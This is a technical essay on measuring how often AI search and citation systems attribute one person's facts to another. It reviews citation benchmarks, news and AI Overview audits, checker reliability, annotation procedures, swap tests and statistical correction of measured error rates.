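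We found no test from 2025 or 2026 that changes only the person in a claim and reports how often a strong model detects the change, though one may exist. The automatic version of D-FActScore checked for text that merges different people into one, but it relied on models from 2023. The scores from BUMP and INFUSE are no substitute, because the checkers that produced them worked differently and were much weaker.

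### Whether stronger models have solved the problem

With a sentence this simple, a current model would probably see easily that passage 1 is about Stein's conviction, even if older or smaller models might not. This is supported by GPT-6 Sol's low rate of missed errors on RAGTruth and by the entity check for drugs, which caught nearly all the answers that applied evidence about the wrong drug.

But neither result covers the hard cases. A checker that flags 29 percent of clean responses will catch many errors without identifying what is wrong with them. The drug check specifically compared the drug in the evidence with the drug in the question, but a general checker has no instruction to do that. Real reports also contain pronouns, nested quotations and people who share a name, which a test on a single clear sentence doesn't cover.

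A swap test could settle the matter. It takes a claim that a passage supports, changes only the person, and measures how often the checker notices. Passage 1 gives three versions:

| Claim | Change | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A court convicted Paul Stein of fraud in 2019. | None | Supported |
| A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019. | Someone else in the passage | Unsupported |
| A court convicted Peter Hale of fraud in 2019. | Someone not in the passage | Unsupported |

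The first version shows whether a checker rejects too much. Comparing the other two shows whether a wrong name taken from the passage is harder to catch than one from outside it. BUMP made the same comparison for details in general. If a current model accepted nearly all the original claims and rejected both kinds of false claim equally often, the objection would be correct for that kind of text.

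Tests of whether a checker notices the wrong person should use invented or obscure people. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models graded answers against a reference answer that researchers had swapped for a different one. All the models, including GPT-4o, became much less accurate, apparently because they relied on information from their training instead of the reference. A checker trained on a celebrity's biography could reject a swapped claim without using the passage, so its score would overstate how well it detects swapped claims about less famous people.

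The number of test claims also matters. If a checker catches all 300 swapped claims in a test, its true miss rate on similar claims is very probably below 1 percent, since the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims. If it catches all 30 in a smaller test, the rate could still be as high as 10 percent.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) applies this kind of test to medical decisions. It inserts known faults into records of clinical actions and compares a judge's verdicts on the faulty and original versions, separately for each type of fault. The two best models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, scored 0.81 for telling the versions apart, and combining six models raised this to about 0.85. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training, did worse than ordinary Gemma, particularly on wrong doses. Even for the strongest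 model, only 25 percent of warnings would be correct if 1 percent of the actions were faulty, and 63 percent if 5 percent were. A swap test that reported the same figures for claims about people would show how many false accusations a checker catches and how many true statements it wrongly flags.

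## What citation benchmarks measure and leave out

A swap test would directly measure whether a checker detects the wrong person, but developers usually rely on citation benchmarks, which have a broader purpose. Some benchmarks use a checker to grade systems that write answers. Others grade the checkers themselves against labels that people assigned or researchers built into the examples. None of the benchmarks below has a separate label for a claim about the wrong person. If the checker detects such a claim, the claim usually counts as unsupported, like an invented fine or a wrong date.

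### ALCE and FACTS Grounding

Gao and colleagues introduced their formulas for citation recall and precision as part of ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions. A thousand come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions such as when the US broke away from England, where the answer could be 1776 or 1783. Another thousand ask for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears, and the rest are requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. ALCE scores each sentence or list item by using an entailment model with 11 billion parameters to determine whether the cited passages support it.

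In 2023 ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 74 percent on the ambiguous questions, 51 percent on the explanations and 21 percent on the lists. Those scores are too old to describe current systems, but the comparison with human judges still shows what happens when a developer optimises for a checker. The entailment model's judgments matched human judgments 85 percent of the time on recall and 78 percent of the time on precision. Gao and colleagues then had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the entailment model scored highest on recall. In the sample that people also judged, recall on the ambiguous questions rose by 8.6 points when measured by the model but only 4.6 points when measured by people. On the explanations, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points.

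An answer can score highest because its citations are better or because the checker failed to detect its errors. If a checker tends to miss role errors, choosing answers by its score will filter out other errors and leave the role errors in place.

ALCE also measures whether an answer is correct, partly because a system could copy the top search result, cite it and get nearly perfect citation scores. For the ambiguous questions, the correctness score depends only on whether the expected short answers appear somewhere in the text. An answer that names two people correctly but swaps what they did would get a perfect correctness score.

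*ALiiCE* (2024) criticises ALCE for scoring whole sentences. In one of its examples, the cited passages together exceed the entailment model's input limit, so the model may miss part of the evidence. If the missing part contains the sentence that names Paul Stein, the model has to judge a claim about the conviction without the text showing who was convicted.

In FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, a model receives a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and must answer only from the document. The benchmark doesn't use citations. Several language models judge whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports all of it. The original version had 1,719 examples, and an updated one became part of the larger FACTS Benchmark Suite in December 2025. A single wrong name or date should make the whole answer fail, so the score doesn't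 distinguish errors about people from other errors. Each request comes with only one document, so a model has little opportunity to merge people from different web pages.

### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

Deep research agents are harder to grade because they choose their own sources from the open web. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions drawn from a pool of 130. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with the pages it cited. Each pair then got three separate scores:

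- **Link works:** the page opens.
- **Relevant content:** the page covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check:** the page backs the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

A language model judged relevance and factual accuracy, and the researchers calibrated the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. These are the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
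|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

At least 46 percent of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic but failed the fact check. A reader who clicks a few links to see whether they look reasonable would miss most of the failed citations.

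The fact-check scores may be somewhat too low. When a passage ends with a citation, the program applies that citation to every uncited sentence before it, though it may apply only to the last one. The judge also checks each page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it can fail against both. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered about 30 questions, not 130.

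In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. With a limit of two calls, GPT-5.4 passed the fact check 79 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 80 percent. With 150 calls, the rates fell to 17 and 58 percent, respectively. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. Reports based on more searching may also make more ambitious claims, which are harder to support, so confusion may not be the only cause of the decline.

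The researchers suggest that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to conflate facts from different sources. Merging people who share a name is one form of this, but the researchers' scores can't show how often it happened. The fact check scores a fact zero whether the page contradicts it, the page doesn't mention it, or the judge is unsure about it.

Suppose a report states that a court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud and links to the article containing passage 1. The link works and the page is clearly relevant, since it is about Ruiz and a fraud conviction, so only the fact check could catch the error. Under that check, a fact passes if it is "supported or consistent" with the page and fails if it is absent from it. Passage 1 doesn't mention a conviction of Ruiz but doesn't rule one out, so a judge could either pass or fail the claim.

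Some citation benchmarks test whether a model can find a source, but not whether the source supports the claim. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a citation in a scientific text and asked models to find the cited paper. The best model they tested, Gemma 4 31B, found it 72 percent of the time. A model could do this task perfectly and still misreport what the sources contain.

### Benchmarks that grade checkers

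*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven collections of claims and evidence, most of them from AI answers that people had already checked. It reduces the collections' various labels to two, "attributable" and "not attributable", and half the examples have each label. The test sets contain 3,296 examples, and another 14,520 are for training and tuning checkers.

GPT-4, reasoning step by step, averaged an F1 score of 73 percent on the four collections that also supplied training examples and 79 percent on the other three. It tended to err by accepting unsupported claims, including 37 percent of those in the HAGRID collection and 53 percent of those in ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 stricter instructions, the main effect was that it wrongly accepted fewer claims and wrongly rejected more.

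In a review of 321 GPT-3.5 errors, 66 percent involved a detail the model had overlooked or misread. That category includes names, dates, numbers, places and logical connections, so the rate for names alone is unknown. In another 16 percent, the evidence was incomplete or ambiguous.

One of the ambiguous cases involves a person's identity. The claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The evidence says that "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough" won, but doesn't give Pickler's first name. The human label is "not attributable", but GPT-3.5 accepted the claim and added that Kellie Pickler "did indeed win" that season. The claim is true, but the checker supplied the first name itself. Filling in a missing first name this way could also lead it to attribute one MacIsaac's convictions to another.

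The Pickler label was stricter than the one most readers would give, and annotators can't be relied on to catch every such case because, like the AIS raters, they may not know that two people share a name. If they label a claim that merges the two people as attributable, the benchmark will count a checker's correct rejection as an error.

By default, Li and colleagues gave the checkers only the claim and its evidence. Adding the question or the rest of the answer didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Leaving out that context may be right for the average score, but if a claim begins with "she", the checker has no way to identify the person.

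In 2024, Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett assembled a similar collection, LLM-AggreFact, from existing datasets of AI-written summaries and answers. It labels each claim as supported or unsupported by a document.

CAQA, which Nan Hu and colleagues introduced the same year, has about 161,000 examples and four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. The researchers generated the examples from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. To make a contradictory example, they replaced the answer in the evidence with something else of the same type. When the answer is a person, this comes close to a swap test. But the label is the same whether the replacement is a person, a city or a film, so a checker's score on contradictory examples doesn't show how well it detects when one person has been replaced with another.

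### How each benchmark would score the wrong person

The table shows what would happen to a claim that attributes one person's conviction to another. Nobody seems to have counted how many claims in these benchmarks are about people.

| Benchmark | What it judges | Size | Score for a wrong-person error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | A sentence or list item with its cited passages | 3,000 questions | Unsupported if noticed. Merged namesakes could pass because the checker reads the passages together. |
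| FACTS Grounding | A whole answer and one document | 1,719 examples at launch | The whole answer fails if the judges notice. |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | A sentence and one cited page | 14 models, pool of 130 questions | Passes on link and relevance. Fails the fact check if noticed, with the same score as a missing fact. |
| AttributionBench | A checker's verdict on a claim | 3,296 test examples | "Not attributable", unless the annotator missed it. |
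| LLM-AggreFact | A checker's verdict on a claim | 7,336 pairs in eight of its datasets | Unsupported, unless the annotator missed it. |
| CAQA | A checker's verdict on an answer | About 161,000 examples | Usually contradictory or irrelevant, as for any other wrong entity. |

### Whether a good checker stays good

An evaluator with no labelled examples of wrong-person errors might pick a checker that does well on a general benchmark and hope it also detects those errors. Ding and colleagues tested a milder assumption, that a checker that works on one dataset of AI answers will work on another.

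Researchers ran eight automatic scorers on the four collections that supply AttributionBench's main test set, 1,610 examples in all. None qualified as transferable, which required an AUC within the 95 percent confidence interval of the best scorer's on every collection.

The table shows the AUC of four of them, where guessing would score 0.5. MNLI is a standard entailment model, and MiniCheck is a checker that Tang and colleagues trained to compare claims with documents. BERTScore compares the words of two texts by meaning, so near-synonyms count as matches. The last column shows Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers prompted to rate support on samples from the same collections. VitaminC, in the bottom row, is a separate test of short, edited claims.

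| Dataset | MNLI | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Word overlap | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AttributedQA | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.918 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.818 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.539 | 0.731 |
| LFQA | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.909 | 0.802 | 0.878 |
| VitaminC | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.596 | 0.619 | – |

MNLI is the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore does best. Evidence in LFQA is about three times as long, averaging 321 words compared with 103 in AttributedQA, and entailment models are known to struggle with long premises. Length isn't the whole explanation, because for evidence of 89 to 180 words, MNLI still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA.

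Choosing the scorer with the best average doesn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues picked the best average performer on three collections, used it on the fourth, and repeated this for each collection. The chosen scorer's AUC averaged 0.172 below the best available. Using MiniCheck everywhere would have reduced that gap to 0.044, but nobody could have known that from three collections. Four scorers each came first on at least one of eight LLM-AggreFact datasets, and MNLI ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck won four of the eight, though its developers also assembled that benchmark.

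The VitaminC row is the most relevant to wrong-person errors. BERTScore has the best result on LFQA but does only slightly better than guessing on VitaminC, probably because a small edit leaves most of the words unchanged. Swapping one name for another is also a small edit, so an evaluator who chose BERTScore for its LFQA result could end up with one of the worst tools for detecting wrong-person errors. This is an inference, since VitaminC isn't specifically about people, but the Jaccard scores for the two claims about Stein's conviction illustrate the same weakness.

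Another of their experiments tested whether scorers could find the right passage among distracting ones, but didn't test whether they could judge support. For each sentence in an answer, the researchers mixed its source passages with the five passages from other questions that shared the most words with the sentence. Word overlap ranked a wrong passage first 22.5 percent of the time, and semantic similarity did so 6.6 percent of the time. An entailment model, run on a smaller sample, failed 41.5 percent of the time. The task would probably be harder with namesakes, because a passage about the wrong Ana Ruiz can match the sentence in topic as well as in wording.

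The prompted model always did better than guessing, so it is the safest choice in the table. But it costs roughly 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15 percent of the sampled examples had no usable score. Agreement between two such models also doesn't show that they are right. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 examples, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 with each other and about 0.47 with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that gap may come from errors in the human labels, as Huang and Lane's results on annotation mistakes suggest. The two models may also make the same mistakes, which comparing their labels wouldn't reveal.

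### Audits of answers about the news

Benchmarks use fixed questions and often fixed documents, whereas audits examine the answers the public gets from deployed products. Answers about the news are especially relevant because so many are about named people.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. An answer could have both kinds of problem.

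The 31 percent mainly measures wrong or missing citations. An earlier study found similar faults in AI search tools, which fabricated links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals (Fortune, 2025). If a copied article supports every word of an answer, the original publisher loses credit but nobody named in the story is worse off.

A smaller BBC study from February 2025 counted quotations separately. Of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13 percent differed from the article or didn't appear in it. That figure doesn't separate three kinds of error. A quotation is misattributed only if the words belong to someone else, and it is fabricated if the assistant made them up. If the assistant changed the right speaker's words, the error is closer to overstatement, though it can still misrepresent the speaker badly.

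The same study found that 19 percent of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, including wrong numbers, dates and statements about people. A citation check wouldn't catch some of the errors about people. ChatGPT and Copilot, for example, described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office after they had left, and if they took this from an old article, the article supports it.

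These audits provide estimates of how often assistants cite badly and how often they misquote. Neither audit reports how often assistants attach a fact to the wrong person. Those errors are included in the accuracy figures of 19 and 20 percent and could be a small part of them.

### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

The largest audit of unsupported statements in AI Overviews is by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches and got 7,583 overviews. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split these into claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, it classed 11.0 percent as unsupported:

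- For 7.0 percent, no cited page addressed the claim.
- For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4 percent, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

These categories don't correspond to fabrication and misattribution. The false claim that a court convicted Ana Ruiz and an invented fine would both belong in the first group.

The 11 percent figure may be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, so a claim from YouTube or Facebook would look unsupported. If all the potentially affected claims were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather and school-closure pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

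But the method is probably too lenient on wrong-person errors. The model replaced pronouns with full names, which helps with role errors, but it compared each claim with all the cited pages together, so a claim that confused two people with the same name could still pass. For example, an overview that attributed another man's convictions to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could pass if one cited page was about MacIsaac and another gave only the convicted man's surname.

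Sports made up 51 percent of the audit's searches and entertainment 15 percent. People who trend in those categories tend to be famous, so private individuals who share a name with a criminal would rarely appear. When the same search returned an overview on two dates, the text was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases, so the audit could miss a false accusation that a user saw.

Oumi, an AI company, found a much higher figure in a study for the *New York Times*. The study used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. In early 2026, about 91 percent of the overviews Oumi could assess gave the right answer, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported. Of the individual claims, 33 percent were unsupported.

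The gap between 11 and 33 percent may be mainly due to which text counted as the source. Oumi used only the fragments of each page that Google's links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used whole pages. If a fragment begins after the sentence with the person's name, a correct claim will look unsupported. The questions and checkers also differed.

The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37 percent with Gemini 2 to 56 percent with Gemini 3, even though accuracy improved. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed this decline in support. Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version. That answers the objection about accuracy, but the objection hardly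 affects the support figures, which don't depend on SimpleQA's answers.

A third audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), used an open checker from Oumi to examine Google's overviews on medical questions. It identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 against a cited source, because Google had cited nothing for some of the others and the researchers couldn't recover all the cited pages for the rest. A support rate from this audit therefore covers about half of the statements. On 100 statements, the checker's verdicts matched human judgments 81 percent of the time.

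One overview included an unsupported instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages gave that instruction, but the audit can't establish whether it was fabricated without a log of the pages that Google retrieved.

### How much a high citation score rules out

If a checker finds that 95 percent of a system's claims have support, it is tempting to conclude that at most 5 percent don't. That conclusion holds only if the checker misses nothing. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, m the share of those that the checker misses, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share it reports as unsupported is

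r = (1 − m) × u + f × (1 − u)

If the checker flags 5 percent of claims as unsupported, never flags a supported claim, and misses a fifth of the unsupported ones, the true share of unsupported claims is 5/0.8, or 6.25 percent. If it misses half, the true share is 10 percent.

The audit by Xu and colleagues shows how much wrongly accepted claims can affect the estimated share of unsupported claims. People reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, 40 of which had accepted a claim. They found two of the 40 too generous, though they may only have changed the verdict from clear to vague support. With a sample this small, the true rate of such mistakes could be about 1 to 17 percent. If 5 percent of all the accepted claims were actually unsupported, that would add about 4,400 claims and raise the share of claims counted as unsupported from 11.0 to 15.5 percent.

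The uncertainty is greater for wrong-person errors because m is an average over all kinds of error. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 unsupported claims, 20 of them about the wrong person. If checker A catches 900 claims, including all 20, and checker B catches 900 but none of the 20, their detection rates on the benchmark are identical.

Suppose an evaluator uses both checkers on a system that answers questions about people with common names. Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are unsupported, and half of those are about the wrong person. If each checker performs as it did on the benchmark and raises no false alarms, A flags 38 claims and B flags 18. The share of claims that appear supported is then 96.2 percent with A and 98.2 percent with B. An evaluator who had only the benchmark results would have no reason to prefer A, and might take B's higher figure as a sign that the system is doing well.

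A benchmark can distinguish the two checkers only if it contains enough wrong-person errors and reports them separately. ALCE includes a thousand ambiguous questions from ASQA, but many are ambiguous about a date or an event rather than a person, and ALCE's checker still tests one sentence at a time. WhoQA and AmbigBio contain hundreds or thousands of shared names, but they test the models that write answers. Checkers that score well on AttributionBench or LLM-AggreFact may never have been tested on similar material.

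## Measuring wrong-person errors in a working system

The operator of a search assistant can't learn from a citation benchmark how often the system attaches one person's facts to another, because benchmarks score such errors together with other unsupported claims. The quantity to estimate is the misattribution rate:

misattribution rate = claims about people that rest on genuine content about someone else ÷ all claims about people

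"Rest on" follows the output definition here, so a claim counts if a passage the model received supports the same claim about another person. The share of answers with at least one such error is also worth reporting, because it can be much higher. If 1 percent of claims are misattributed, each answer makes 20 claims, and errors are independent, about 18 percent of answers contain an error.

### Collecting the answers

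The evaluator should include people who share a name and people who appear in news stories about somebody else's wrongdoing, such as detectives, defence lawyers, court reporters and victims, because the error is likely for both groups. The evaluator also needs a random sample of the people users ask about to estimate how often the error occurs in everyday use.

The choice of test questions can greatly change the measured failure rate. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. When a language model planned each round of questions based on which kinds had already produced bad answers, 7.1 percent of answers failed, compared with 2.9 percent when the program picked the kinds of question at random.

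The evaluator can calculate the system's overall misattribution rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all claims, rather than using the rate for high-risk names alone. If 8 percent of claims about high-risk people and 1 percent of other claims are misattributed, and claims about high-risk people make up a tenth of the total, the overall rate is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 percent.

Khairy and colleagues also come close to measuring role errors. A language model classified 16 percent of the failures as attributing a statement, proposal or objection to the wrong participant. Their figures imply that this happened in about 0.6 percent of GPT-5.2-chat's answers and 3 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's. The questions were chosen to be hard, though, and the assistants had the whole transcript instead of retrieved passages.

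The evaluator should ask each question several times, on different dates and in different wordings. James Keene's complaint lists false statements that kept changing over 17 months, so a single query could easily have missed them. For every answer, the evaluator should save all the passages the model received, cited or not, and the pages they came from. An outsider can save only the cited pages and so can get only a lower limit on misattribution, because the content may have come from a page that the answer doesn't cite.

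Each claim also needs a description of its subject, such as "Ana Ruiz, the detective in the Stein case". If the question specifies the person, the evaluator should write the description before reading the answer, because a description taken from the answer, as in decontextualisation, may already combine two people. If the question is only "Who is Ana Ruiz?", the evaluator has to group the claims by the person a reader would think they describe, as D-FActScore does.

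### The identity check

An identity check compares the person in the claim with the person in the passage:

1. Find the matching content in the passage and work out whom it concerns, following pronouns and quotations back to a name.
2. List what the passage and its page reveal about that person, such as occupation, employer, age, home town and relatives.
3. Compare the list with the description in the claim, and record "same person", "different person" or "can't tell".

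The first step catches role errors, and the other two catch same-name merging.

Banks face a similar task when they screen customers against sanctions lists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 755,540 pairs of records. Analysts had judged whether many of these pairs described the same person or organisation. One pair describes two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their national ID numbers and fathers' names differ, but a rule-based program gave them a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum. An identity check should therefore give a single firm conflict more weight than several matching details.

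GPT-4o, the best language model that Smith and colleagues tested, reached an F1 score of 99.0 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for the rules. A program that always answers "same" would score 87.0 percent, so both results are less impressive than they look. The records also have labelled fields for details that news reports rarely mention, such as a father's name.

Checks on ordinary text can do much worse. In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026), a model had to decide whether a passage supported an answer for exactly the entity in the question. In a web-scale test, it accepted near-namesakes in 43 of 65 cases. The entity check for drugs was far more accurate, but drug names are easier to tell apart. The name of the "identity alignment" score in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* can also mislead, because the score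 measures how well surface forms correspond, and two different women named Ana Ruiz would match perfectly.

"Can't tell" should remain a separate result. If 20 of 1,000 claims are about the wrong person and the evaluator can't tell for another 15, the wrong-person rate is between 2.0 and 3.5 percent.

### Labelling the claims

With the identity check done, an annotator can label each claim by asking these questions in order:

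1. Does a passage, or several together, establish the claim about this very person? If so, it is **supported**.
2. Does a passage report the same content about somebody else? If so, it is **misattributed**, and the annotator notes whether it is a role error or same-name merging.
3. Does a passage report something weaker about the right person, such as an allegation instead of a ruling? If so, it is **overstated**.
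4. If none of these applies, it is **fabricated**, though it may still be true.

Some claims fit two labels. If one passage reports that Stein was convicted of fraud and another reports that Ruiz was accused of it, the claim "a court convicted Ruiz of fraud" could be a misattribution or an overstatement. The annotator should record both labels, and the evaluator can use the removal test if the claim is serious enough to justify the work.

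Annotators need to see the question, the whole answer, the description of the person, every passage with its surrounding page, and whatever is known about others with the same name. Chiang and Lee gave their annotators the Wikipedia pages of everyone with the name, but told them to ignore those pages while counting how many people a paragraph seemed to describe. OpenSanctions analysts see two records side by side, may consult outside sources when a case is ambiguous, and can revise a logged judgment when they get new evidence. Annotators shouldn't see the checker's verdict, because it could influence their own.

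At least two people should label the same claims independently, and the evaluator should report their agreement before they discuss any differences. Simple percentages are misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 30 of 1,000 claims as misattributed but have only 15 of these in common. They agree on 97 percent of the claims, although only a third of the 45 claims that at least one of them marked were marked by both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, shows the problem better:

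κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.970 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.48

An evaluation should measure annotators' agreement that a claim is wrong separately from their agreement on the type of error. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), two annotators chose the same category 84 percent of the time when both had marked the same words as wrong.

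### Testing the checker with swaps

People can't label every answer, so an automatic checker does most of the labeling, flagging claims about the wrong person. A swap test estimates the checker's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong-person claims it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of all other claims it doesn't flag.

The evaluator measures sensitivity by altering claims that people have confirmed as supported. Replacing the person with somebody else from the same passage imitates a role error. Keeping the name but changing the description imitates same-name merging, as when "Ana Ruiz, the pastry chef, opened a shop" becomes "Ana Ruiz, the detective, opened a shop". The evaluator measures specificity by running the checker on unchanged claims, which should include some fabricated and overstated ones because a checker might mistake an invented fine for a wrong-person error.

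Another option is to change the source instead of the answer. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) used this method after finding too few natural errors to test a detector. It removed one of the arguments given to the model, so that part of the model's original answer no longer had support. Similarly, swapping the names Ruiz and Stein in passage 1 would turn a true claim into a role error without changing the system's wording.

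Artificial errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) generated false claims by replacing a name with another from the same document. In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong even without the source. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), two older checkers scored almost perfectly on this kind of test, which suggests they may have become too specialised in its simple errors.

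Khairy and colleagues report that their evaluator caught 93 of 95 speaker swaps. But GPT-5.2 both wrote the swaps and powered the evaluator, which had already given all the original answers high marks. For each swap, GPT-5.2 had to quote a transcript line that contradicted it. Real errors may not have such clear counterevidence, and a checker may misread a difficult sentence the same way as the system that wrote the answer.

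In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied 234 corrections in a Japanese newspaper and imitated the common kinds of error by replacing words and numbers. But 30 of the real errors involved whole phrases, which simple replacement couldn't reproduce. Swapping one name for another likewise fails to reproduce errors that distort a whole sentence.

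Swaps can also be harder to detect than real errors. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that the checker AlignScore fails on claims with altered names, and describes a better version trained on claims whose names were changed to similar, realistic ones. A test full of near-identical names could make a checker look worse than it would on ordinary role errors, where the two names are usually different.

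The evaluator should report sensitivity separately for each kind of swap and compare it with sensitivity on real errors. To find real errors, people have to label a random sample of claims, including claims the checker passed. If 3 percent of claims contained such errors, they would have to read about 1,000 claims to find 30.

### Correcting the measured rate

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 38 of 1,000 claims. As in the earlier formula for unsupported claims, the share it flags, p, combines real errors with false alarms. If θ is the true rate,

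p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.038 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 0.031

So about 31 of the 1,000 claims are misattributed, or 3.1 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong person | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| No such error | 19 | 950 | 969 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

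About half the checker's flags are false alarms, and it misses about 12 errors. The raw figure of 3.8 percent is fairly close to the estimate only because these mistakes partly cancel out.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and shows that it works even if errors are much more common in the data used to test the checker than in the system's answers. A swap test can therefore contain as many false claims as true ones.

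The estimate holds only if the checker catches real errors as often as it catches swaps. The same 38 flags imply an error rate of 4.7 percent if the checker catches 40 percent of real errors, and 2.0 percent if it catches 90 percent.

When errors are rare, specificity matters even more. A specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.98 would lower the estimate from 3.1 to 1.4 percent. At 0.96 the formula gives a negative rate, because false alarms alone should have produced about 40 flags, more than were observed. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible result like this can mean that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the population under study.

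They also give the variance of the estimate. With n claims checked, m known errors used to measure sensitivity and r error-free claims used to measure specificity, it is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/r] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)²

In the example, if the evaluator measured sensitivity on 200 swapped claims and specificity on 200 others, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to about 7 percent. Measuring specificity on 2,000 claims narrows the interval to between 0.8 and 5.4 percent. Edwards and colleagues show the same problem with a rapid HIV test. Twelve of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

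The formula also treats claims as independent, but 1,000 claims about 50 people aren't, since one search that mixes up two people can produce ten false claims about the same person. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a related problem in using GPT-5.4 to compare reviewers' comments on scientific papers. It calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole papers instead of individual pairs of comments. An evaluator can sample people the same way, keeping all the claims about each person together.

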